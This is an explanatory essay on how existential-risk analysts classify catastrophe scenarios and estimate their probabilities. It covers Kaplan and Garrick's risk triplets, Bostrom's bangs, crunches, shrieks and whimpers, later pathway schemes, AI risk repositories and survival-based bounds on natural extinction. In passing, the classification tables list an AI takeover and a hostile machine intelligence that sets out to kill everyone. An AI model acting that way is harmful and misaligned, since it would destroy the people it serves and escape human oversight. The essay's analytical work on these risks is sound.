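# Scenario classification and probability estimates in existential-risk analysis

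## What a risk analysis has to answer

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at this category by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom's candidates include nuclear war, an engineered virus, a badly programmed superintelligence and the impact of a large asteroid or comet.

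Analysts of existential risk classify the ways a catastrophe could unfold and estimate how likely each one is. Bostrom's grid classifies risks by scope and intensity, and he treats probability as a separate third dimension. Someone who knows that a risk is global and terminal still does not know whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

### Three questions and a set of triplets

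The standard account of how the two kinds of work fit together comes from engineering, and it is two decades older than Bostrom's paper. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers them by drawing up a list in which every line has three entries: a scenario s_i (a described course of events), its probability p_i, and a measure x_i of the damage it would do. The risk is the whole list:

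R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Engineering students still learn the formula. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a textbook chapter, applies it to a bridge over a river:

| Scenario (s_i) | Probability (p_i) | Consequence in euros (x_i) |
|---|---|---|
| The support beams fail | 0.04 | 2,000,000 |
| Water scours away the ground around the foundation | 0.03 | 300,000 |
| A car accident stops the traffic | 0.10 | 50,000 |
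| Damage to the pavement stops the traffic | 0.08 | 700,000 |
| Normal operation | 0.75 | 0 |

Multiplying each probability in such a table by its consequence and adding the results gives the expected loss, which is €150,000 for the bridge. A bridge certain to cost its owner €150,000 would have the same expected loss, but its owner would be in a quite different position. Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected the common saying that risk is probability times consequence. They preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and plot the chance of losing at least a given amount. For the bridge, that chance is 25% for €50,000 or more, 12% for €700,000 or more and 4% for €2 million or more. The distinction matters a good deal for existential-risk analysis, which is concerned only with the most severe losses on that curve.

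### Hazards are what remains without the probabilities

Kaplan and Garrick also defined, in a footnote, what an analyst has when the middle entry is missing. A hazard is a set of pairs:

H = {(s_i, x_i)}

Their example is the ocean, which is a source of danger whether or not anybody sails on it. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. Both could drown in mid-ocean, and drowning is equally bad for both, but its probability, p_i, is lower on the liner.

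This footnote applies directly to classifications of catastrophe. Sorting scenarios by origin or mechanism, then adding what each class would do to humanity, produces a set of pairs. However fine the sorting, these pairs describe hazards, and they become a statement of risk only when somebody supplies the p_i. The p_i cannot be inferred from the pairs. Without its middle column, the bridge table would fit a bridge about to collapse just as well as one that will stand for centuries.

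### Categories, and the one for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that their scenarios are really categories of scenarios. In a reactor analysis, for example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The s_i are therefore already a classification, and Kaplan and Garrick said its categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into two of them. If a list has one row for nuclear war and another for global famine, a war that causes a famine belongs in both, and an analyst who adds the two probabilities counts it twice.

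A list can meet that condition and still leave things out. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, had made this complaint. The possible scenarios are infinite in number, they argued, and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point about the method but not the conclusion that the reactors should stay unbuilt, since an analysis of any alternative to reactors would be incomplete in the same way. They then extended the list by one more category, s_(N+1), which holds every scenario not listed elsewhere. With this residual class the list is logically complete. (Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions has one too, under the heading "Something unforeseen".)

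They admitted that this looks like a trick. Its merit, they thought, is that it turns a complaint into a question with an answer: what probability should the residual class have? And there is always one piece of evidence to go on, namely that no such scenario has happened yet, because otherwise it would be on the list under its own name. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then applies as it does to any other category. Write φ for the frequency of unlisted scenarios per year and E for the evidence that none has occurred in T years of experience:

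p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the analyst's probability for a given frequency before looking at the evidence (the prior), and p(φ | E) is the probability afterwards. If unlisted scenarios occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a clean record over T years, p(E | φ), is e^(−φT). At a rate of one event per decade, the chance of seeing none in 100 years is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length almost rules out that rate. At one event per thousand years the chance is 90%, and at one per million years it is 99.99%. A clean century therefore barely helps distinguish these last two rates, although they differ by a factor of a thousand, and their relative probability depends mostly on the prior.

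Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, describes the same limit in experiments on laboratory animals. If none of a hundred mice falls ill after a dose, the experimenter can be confident that the true rate of illness is low, but does not know how low. Kaplan and Garrick were therefore right that the residual class goes through the same procedure as any other category, but the resulting estimate may be very vague, especially for the rare events that matter here. It is also easy to forget the class altogether. The TU Delft chapter recommends an "other" scenario, but its bridge table assigns all the probability left over from the four listed problems to normal operation, so an unlisted failure gets a probability of exactly zero.

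### Frequency and probability

The p_i need a definition, because people use the word "probability" for two things, which Kaplan and Garrick named separately. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin. It can be measured, at least in principle, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. A probability is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick set its scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the degree of confidence that someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has that its number will be 632 or less. The same scale can be used for events that will happen once or never, such as a particular horse winning tomorrow's race.

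On this view, a probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who had heard about the snake would have disagreed. Bostrom applied the same idea to the first atomic bomb test. There was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew then, there was some probability of disaster.

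Kaplan later wrote that frequency suits repetitive situations and probability suits "one shot" situations, such as a mission to Mars. He thought a third format, which combines the two, was the most useful. In this format, the analyst treats the frequency as a real but unknown quantity and draws a probability curve over its possible values. The curve is broad when there is little evidence and narrows towards a spike as evidence comes in. This suggests that a probability is well supported when observations have narrowed the curve and different observations would have moved it.

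Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical numbers, so probability describes a state of mind but is not personal. They took this from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who was writing about an idealised reasoner, and it holds only if the two people share all their background knowledge, including whatever goes into the prior. This condition hardly matters when data are plentiful, because the data outweigh the prior. Two analysts of a catastrophe that has never happened have no such data, so their estimates can still differ because their priors do. Kaplan and Garrick told people who complained of insufficient data that in that case "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", which may be true but does not make the resulting number more reliable.

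### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The first formal warning about the near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 contained a complete triplet, with unusually good evidence for the probability. A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, issued the warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*. The scenario was an impact on that date, somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. The probability was 1.3%, and the consequence was severe blast damage.

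Over the next four weeks, only the probability changed much. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports a rise from 2.3% to a peak of 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. New data lowered it to 1.5% the next day and then to 0.28%. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), based on the agency's own calculations, gives a peak of 2.8% and a final value of 0.001%.

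ESA described it as expected that the chance of impact would triple and then fall to zero, though the pattern can look like a mistake followed by a correction. The impact probability is roughly the share of the asteroid's possible orbits that end in a collision, so it changes as observations rule out orbits, even though the asteroid stays on the same path. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

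The estimated chance of a lunar impact on that date then followed the same sequence. It was 0.8% at one point in February 2025 and had reached 4.3% by the time the asteroid faded from view. The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the new measurements cut the uncertainty from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds (a milliarcsecond is a tiny angle on the sky), which was enough to rule out the impact. NASA (2026) explained that the change came from better precision, not a shift in the orbit. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the diameter at about 61 metres and reports that the Webb data exclude any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

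The asteroid 2024 YR4 was never an existential risk. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would probably have to be more than 1 kilometre across to cause human extinction, and more likely 3 to 10 kilometres. A body 1 kilometre across has over 4,000 times the volume of 2024 YR4. A table in the National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) lists local damage comparable to that of the largest existing thermonuclear weapon for a 50-metre object, and complete human extinction for a 10-kilometre one.

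The same table shows how much a frequency and a probability can differ. Objects of about 50 metres strike Earth once in 1,500 years on average. An analyst who knew only this would put the chance of an impact of that size on any particular day at roughly 1 in 550,000. A month of observations of one asteroid raised the figure for 22 December 2032 to more than 1 in 100, and another month lowered it to almost zero. Neither the frequency nor the scenario class, an asteroid striking Earth, changed during that time. The probability fell by a factor of nearly 800 between 18 and 23 February, but someone who knew only the scenario class and the damage it would cause would have seen no difference between the two days.

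The astronomers could follow that fall because they had a well-tested theory of orbits and telescope observations to use with it. Analysts have comparable theory and data for few of the scenarios on Bostrom's list. For many of them, analysts can describe the course of events in detail and say how it would affect humanity, but the p_i rests on thin data or judgement. If analysts have the s_i without well-supported p_i, what does that mean for someone who has to understand or prevent such catastrophes?

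## How catastrophic pathways are sorted into classes

*Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*, a reading list by Aird, distinguishes three ways to classify catastrophe scenarios. Analysts can sort them by the source of the danger (AI or biology, natural or human-made), by the condition humanity ends up in (extinct, collapsed for good or stuck in a dystopia), or by the path from the source to that condition. Bostrom's 2002 scheme sorts mainly by the final condition, while two later schemes, from 2018 and 2020, sort by the path. Their authors had different purposes, which explains most of the differences between the classes.

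### Bostrom's bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom wanted to identify the pitfalls between present-day humanity and what he calls posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater capacities and much longer lives because of technology. He thought that knowing the pitfalls would help people see where to focus their efforts. He sorted them into four classes according to what happens to humanity's potential, and took the class names from a line by T. S. Eliot and the title of a book on general relativity.

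| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Nuclear holocaust, an engineered virus, an asteroid impact |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that halts technology |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but a very narrow one compared with what was possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over, or a single human mind copied into a computer does |
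| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything of value | Evolution erodes its values, hostile aliens conquer it |

Under each heading he also lists "Something unforeseen", so the scheme has four residual classes.

The classes depend on the outcome, so the same hazard can belong to more than one. Bostrom lists nuclear war second among the bangs, although he is not certain that it would kill everyone. He points out that the climatic effects are poorly known and that people reduced to stone-age conditions may be no hardier than any other animal species. When he introduces crunches, he gives all-out nuclear war as an example of a disaster that humanity might survive. If the survivors never regained modern technology, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, the war would have led to a crunch.

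Nuclear war therefore has no fixed class in this scheme. It is a bang if extinction follows and a crunch if a permanent stone age follows, even if the war itself is identical. Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people) as both a bang and a shriek. The collapse of the vacuum, a speculative physics disaster that would destroy everything in its path, would be a bang if a particle accelerator on Earth caused it. If aliens caused it after humanity had spread between galaxies, the destruction would take so long that Bostrom calls it a whimper.

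### Systems, spread and failed prevention

By 2018 researchers had studied many scenarios individually and listed the most worrying ones. In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) objected that there was still no method for getting a comprehensive view across disciplines. They wanted a scheme that would draw on as many sciences as possible, show what different scenarios have in common and expose gaps in knowledge.

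Their subject also differs slightly from Bostrom's. They classify disasters that could kill a significant portion of the human population, so a pandemic that killed a third of humanity would qualify even if the rest recovered. A stable world dictatorship that killed few people would not qualify, though Bostrom might count it as a crunch or a shriek.

Avin and colleagues describe each scenario by three components. One is the critical system that breaks. A critical system is any system or process that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort these systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The later groups depend on the earlier ones. For example, a health service needs living patients and staff, whose organs need working cells.

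Another component is the global spread mechanism. A regional crop failure does not become a global catastrophe unless something spreads the harm around the world. Winds, ocean currents and human networks such as air travel can do this. So can replicators, which are things that get copied as they spread, such as bacteria, computer worms and some ideologies. The last component is the failure of prevention or mitigation, which can happen at any level, from one person misjudging a risk to a breakdown of international cooperation. Avin and colleagues illustrate it with the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

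An asteroid impact shows how the components fit together. People lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads around the world, and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the global food system. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues were looking for such similarities, which are hard to see in Bostrom's list of bangs, where nuclear war is second, asteroids are tenth and supervolcanoes have no entry.

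Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios onto a grid, with critical systems along one side and spread mechanisms along the other, and coloured each cell by how many scenarios pass through it, with red for three or more. They picked familiar and plausible scenarios that covered both natural and human-made threats. The colours depend on that choice, so they don't necessarily show where the danger is greatest. Avin and colleagues also warn that a measure which helps against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

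### One classification for each defence layer

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) chose their classes by asking how each would affect policy. They deal only with extinction, and observe that harmful processes are common but nearly all pose essentially no extinction risk. They attribute this to three layers of defence: prevention, because people avoid and discourage activities that hurt them; response, because people cooperate against harm once they recognise it; and resilience, because people live so widely scattered, some with years of stored food, that a few might survive and rebuild.

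A process has to get through all three layers of defence to cause extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk by its origin (how it gets past prevention), its scaling (how it outruns the response), and its endgame (how it overcomes resilience).

| Layer and classification | Class | What puts a risk in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention: origin | Natural | The cause lies outside human control | An asteroid |
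| | Unseen | A few people trigger it, unaware of the possible harm | A new kind of physics experiment |
| | Accident | A few people trigger it by mistake, though the harm was foreseeable | A pathogen escapes from a laboratory |
| | Malicious | A few people intend the harm | Extreme terrorism |
| | Latent | Many people cause it without knowing | Burning fossil fuels, if the climate is more sensitive than expected |
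| | Commons | Many people know of the damage and carry on | Failure to act together on global warming |
| | Conflict | Many people intend harm | War |
| Response: scaling | Large | The damage is already global when people can first react | An asteroid strike |
| | Leverage | The damage grows enormously in a few steps | A few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war |
| | Cascading | The damage grows in many moderate steps | An epidemic |
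| Resilience: endgame | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could plausibly be | A gamma-ray burst |
| | Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A deadly disease with a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone or something sets out to reach everybody | A hostile machine intelligence |
| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life | Years without harvests |
| | Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs for long-term survival | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |

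Seven origins, three kinds of scaling and five endgames make 105 possible combinations, and the paper works through five of them. Two of these are nuclear wars. In one, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch its missiles, and the nuclear winter that follows kills everyone (accident, leverage, habitat). In the other, a conventional war escalates, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors (conflict, leverage, capability). Bostrom would also separate these wars, because they end differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would separate them even if they ended the same way, because preventing a false alarm takes different measures from preventing an escalation.

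Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concentrate on why nobody stopped a disaster and deliberately ignore which system it damages. Their classes are much coarser than those of Avin and colleagues, who list 45 critical systems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two schemes as complementary.

### An engineered pandemic in all three schemes

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus and the resulting pandemic kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this example themselves and classify it as a malicious, cascading, vector risk. Bostrom would call it a bang, and he says it would take an organism that combines long latency with high virulence and mortality. In the scheme of Avin and colleagues, the virus attacks anatomical systems and spreads as a biological replicator, helped by air travel, and society's failure would presumably lie in how it controlled dangerous knowledge and materials.

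Changing one detail at a time shows how differently the schemes work:

| Scenario | Bostrom | Avin and colleagues | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release the virus and everyone dies | Bang | Anatomical systems; replicator and travel networks; failure to control access | Malicious, cascading, vector |
| The virus escapes from a laboratory and everyone dies | Bang | Same systems and spread, but a failure of laboratory safety | Accident, cascading, vector |
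| Terrorists release it, and the survivors never regain modern technology | Crunch | As in the top row | Malicious, cascading, capability, provided that humanity eventually dies out |
| Terrorists release it, a third of humanity dies and the rest recover | Not an existential disaster | As in the top row | Not an extinction |

Bostrom would put the scenario in the same class if the cause were a laboratory accident instead of terrorists. Avin and colleagues would describe it the same way whether humanity went extinct or recovered. Both changes matter to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who note that natural and engineered pandemics could damage the same systems and spread by the same mechanisms but still need different policies. Avin and colleagues could capture that difference with their third component, but they left it out of their grid because it would have split each scenario into many finer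 ones.

One scheme also cannot serve as a more detailed version of another. The terrorist pandemic, an asteroid that ruins the harvests and an AI that kills everyone are all bangs in Bostrom's scheme. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues label the asteroid natural, large and habitat, and the AI unseen, leverage and agency, so no label applies to all three bangs. Their leverage class includes both of their nuclear war scenarios, one of which Bostrom would call a bang and the other a crunch.

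### What makes a classification good

Kaplan and Garrick wanted the categories in a risk analysis to be mutually exclusive and complete, so that they form a partition. Three more tests are useful. Each set of classes should rest on a single principle of division, which rules out a list such as "floods, expensive disasters and disasters at night". Different people should put the same scenario in the same class. The scheme should also suit its intended purpose.

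Bostrom's classes are largely exclusive when each scenario is a complete story, since humanity cannot both die out suddenly and live forever in a stone age. His lists of hazards are not exclusive, as nuclear war shows. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their critical systems overlap. Ocean acidity, for instance, is linked to the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. They also let a scenario involve several systems, so their classes work more like tags. This is harmless when a researcher is looking for shared weak points, but adding up probabilities cell by cell would lead to double counting.

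Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give each risk one class per layer, but they acknowledge that the boundaries are blurred. They put the line between "few" and "many" people at around a hundred thousand or a million. Global warming could be latent or commons, depending on how well people understand it, and they say they are drawing the distinction between habitat and capability only roughly. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of people would technically be indirect, because extinction would still require the survivors to fail to recover, but they think the analysis of direct risks would also apply to it.

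None of the schemes is complete. Avin and colleagues say that a full list may be impossible, and that even exploring every combination in their scheme would not guarantee against "black swans", their term for surprises of this kind. Bostrom's four catch-alls don't quite close the gaps in his scheme. He leaves supervolcanoes, supernovae and several other hazards off the list of bangs because he thinks they are too unlikely to destroy humanity. Since he has foreseen them, they don't belong under "Something unforeseen" either, so they have no class. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a similar gap. A disaster that is neither everywhere nor carried by people might still reach everybody by bad luck, but they give it no class because they consider it too unlikely.

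In both cases a judgement about probability decided what the classification would contain. That is a sensible way to keep a list short, but the absence of supervolcanoes from Bostrom's list reflects his judgement in 2002 and is not evidence that they are harmless. Avin and colleagues included a super-eruption among their eight scenarios, though they were looking for global catastrophes and not specifically for extinction.

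Bostrom's scheme has another gap because it mixes several principles of division. Bostrom defines bangs by their suddenness but separates crunches from shrieks by whether posthumanity arrives. If ordinary human beings died out slowly over many centuries, the disaster would be too gradual for a bang. It would not be a crunch, which requires human life to continue, or a shriek or whimper, which require posthumans. The catch-alls don't cover this case either, because each sits inside one of the four classes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying origin, scaling and endgame separately, although their origin categories still combine how many people were involved with what those people knew and intended.

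None of the three papers reports asking several people to classify the same scenarios independently, so it is unclear how far people would agree when using these schemes. There are reasons to expect some disagreement. Bostrom concedes that nobody can recognise a shriek without first knowing what is desirable. He notes that someone who cares above all about the people now alive might call it an existential disaster if posthumanity arrived smoothly in eighty years' time, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. Most others would probably call it a success. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are unsure how to classify one of their own examples, the AI that wipes out humanity. They label it leverage if a single algorithmic improvement sets it off, but say it might instead be a rapid cascade.

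Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining those categories involves value choices that can affect the ranking. They recommend considering several schemes and borrowing from each. Bostrom's paper cites this work for advice on classifying risks. On this view, there is no reason to look for one correct classification. Bostrom's scheme is useful for thinking about what humanity stands to lose, while Avin and colleagues' scheme is useful for working out which experts to call when a new threat appears. For the pathways themselves, Aird thinks Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme is probably the most useful, but recommends at least skimming the others.

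The five tests do not assess how accurately a scheme predicts the future. For a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, sorting tomorrow's weather into "rain" and "no rain" passes all five without giving the chance of rain. Similarly, a scheme for classifying catastrophes could be exclusive, complete, consistent and useful even if none of its scenarios ever happened.

### Bostrom's ranking and his 25%

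Bostrom classifies risks and estimates their probability in the same paper, but he mostly keeps the two separate, except in the order of his lists. He ranks the eleven bangs roughly by how likely he thinks they are to cause extinction, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (here, self-replicating robots the size of bacteria) and ending with runaway global warming. He introduces the ranking as a basis for discussion and says he isn't making firm assertions. Later in the paper he relies on it slightly more, saying he has tried to indicate the approximate relative probability of the risks.

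This order could not have come from the definition of a bang, which all eleven entries fit equally well, or from frequencies alone. Bostrom ranks "something unforeseen" seventh, ahead of natural disease and asteroids. He can cite a frequency for asteroids, about one impact by a body of a kilometre or more every half a million years, but there is no such record for the unforeseen. He may well be right to rank it higher, though he gives readers no way to check.

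He also compares whole classes. He thinks a crunch is much less probable than a bang, but that shrieks have substantial probability. Again, he adds these judgements after defining the classes.

Bostrom discusses probability in a separate section later in the paper. He explains that one could assign a probability to each way of failing, add these up and subtract the total from one to get humanity's chance of success. He doesn't do this calculation, which would require answers to questions such as how much harder it is to build a defence against destructive nanobots than to build the nanobots. He says that people can make guesses about these questions, then turns to more general arguments, such as what the absence of visible alien civilisations might imply for humanity's prospects. He ends with his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster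 below 25%, and adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher.

Bostrom labels the 25% figure as opinion and does not break it down by class, so it is not connected to the bangs and crunches earlier in the paper. He writes in the same section that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries come from advanced technology, but he does not tie the 25% to that period or give any other deadline, so nobody could score it as a forecast.

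Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate classification from probability estimation even more strictly. They represent the chance of getting past each defence layer with a letter and assign almost no numbers.

### Classifications of AI risk

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 AI risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The database has two classifications that deliberately cut across each other. A causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy sorts them by their effects, from discrimination to weapons development. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, including the subdomain "False or misleading information", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

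The figure of 1,725 depends on how many risks other authors have written down. Adding a seventy-fifth framework might well increase it, even though the world would be no more dangerous. Similarly, a particular domain may have many entries because the risk is serious or because many people have written about it.

The likelihoods came from a separate exercise, in which the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts about 24 AI risks, the same as the number of subdomains in the repository. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in 2025–2030. MIT FutureTech asked them to assume "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments continue their existing practices. The published heatmap shows the average answers.

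*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer in several rounds and see feedback in between. Under business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 risk domains. "Catastrophic" is broader here than Bostrom's category of existential risk. It includes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a disaster could pass either threshold without coming close to ending humanity.

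The 18 figures also cannot be shares of one total, because 18 times 10% is already 180%. Several catastrophes could happen in the same five years, and a single event, such as a false report that leads to an attack, could belong to more than one domain. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the domains overlap, which cannot be worked out from the list of domains or the 18 separate probabilities.

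## Where probability estimates come from

Analysts have estimated the missing p_i by counting past events in the geological record, multiplying the chances of several steps, or stating an opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Of their 66 sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

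### Frequencies in the geological record

The method that relies most directly on observation is to count how often an event has happened and divide by the length of the period. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists several such frequencies. For example, an asteroid at least 5 kilometres across strikes Earth about once every 6 million years, and flood basalts (enormous outpourings of lava) occur about once every 32 million years.

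Even estimates based on counts of past events involve interpretation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two studies of volcanic eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. One puts the average interval between eruptions at 1.1 million years, and the later one puts it at 17,000 years.

Knowing how often a hazard occurs is also not enough to estimate the probability that it causes extinction. Archaeological finds suggest that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could wipe out humanity. An analyst must multiply the frequency of eruptions by the chance that one would kill everybody, and nobody has data on that chance.

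Probability estimates are best grounded for asteroids, because astronomers can look for the next one that might hit. The rate Bostrom cited for asteroids of 1 kilometre or more implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in any given century. But astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of these asteroids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

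### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that data on past events cannot quantify the probability of the most severe catastrophes, because these have never happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead reasoned from the absence of such events. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the rate of natural extinction were high.

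Suppose the chance of extinction from natural causes is m in every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − m)^T. When m is small, this is almost exactly

P(survival for T years) = e^(−mT)

Kaplan and Garrick used the same expression for a record with no events in their residual class. Here, too, it covers hazards that nobody has thought of, if they are natural.

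With m = 1/87,000 and T = 200,000, mT is 2.3 and the chance of survival is 10%. With m = 1/14,000, mT is 14.3 and the chance is about 6 in 10 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual probability of natural extinction is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. A longer record gives a lower bound:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Rate that gives a chance of one in a million |
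|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the probability of the record if the rate is 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the rate is that high. Calculating the second probability requires a prior. An analyst who starts by treating all rates as equally likely gets a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. One who gives equal weight to each factor of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 gets about 0.6%. Both would agree that high rates are unlikely. But as with the residual class, a clean record provides little evidence for one low rate over another, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call their result an upper bound.

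The method assumes that today's natural risk is no higher than its average over the whole period. The rate may vary from year to year, because the calculation would then limit the average rate. The last row of the table assumes more than the others, because it treats the survival of the genus *Homo* as evidence about one species, even though *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* died out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against other evidence. Estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to 1.8 per million species per year, or 1 in 556,000 for a single species. This is well within the 1 in 87,000 bound, although it is higher than 1 in 870,000. Mass extinctions occur about once in 30 million years, even counting 13 smaller ones along with the big five. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the eruption rate implied by the shorter of the two intervals, 17,000 years, exceeds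 even their most cautious bound, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly lower than that bound, 1 in 14,000. The rate does exceed 1 in 87,000, so that bound can only hold if most such eruptions leave survivors, as Toba did.

### Could the record be biased because someone is here to read it?

Only a species that has survived can study its own past. If scientists take a very long time to evolve, they will always find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world is. This observer selection effect could make the bound too low.

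Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the effect by adding a step, such as language or science, that a species must reach before it can study its own history. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening every year, and the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 50,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000.

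In a very dangerous world, the few species that produce scientists must do so early. Suppose producing scientists takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after a thousand. Nearly all species die out first, and those that do produce scientists have typically existed for only about a thousand years by then. Their scientists would find a short record of survival, whereas human scientists have found one of at least 200,000 years.

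The argument fails if it is impossible or almost impossible for scientists to appear early. If every species needs exactly 200,000 years to produce scientists, then all scientists find that their species has survived at least that long, and they can't infer anything from this about the extinction rate up to that point. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have a chance of e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million, of lasting 200,000 years. (They print 1 in 200 million, which doesn't match their formula.) They ask why anyone willing to accept that much luck should rule out science having come early.

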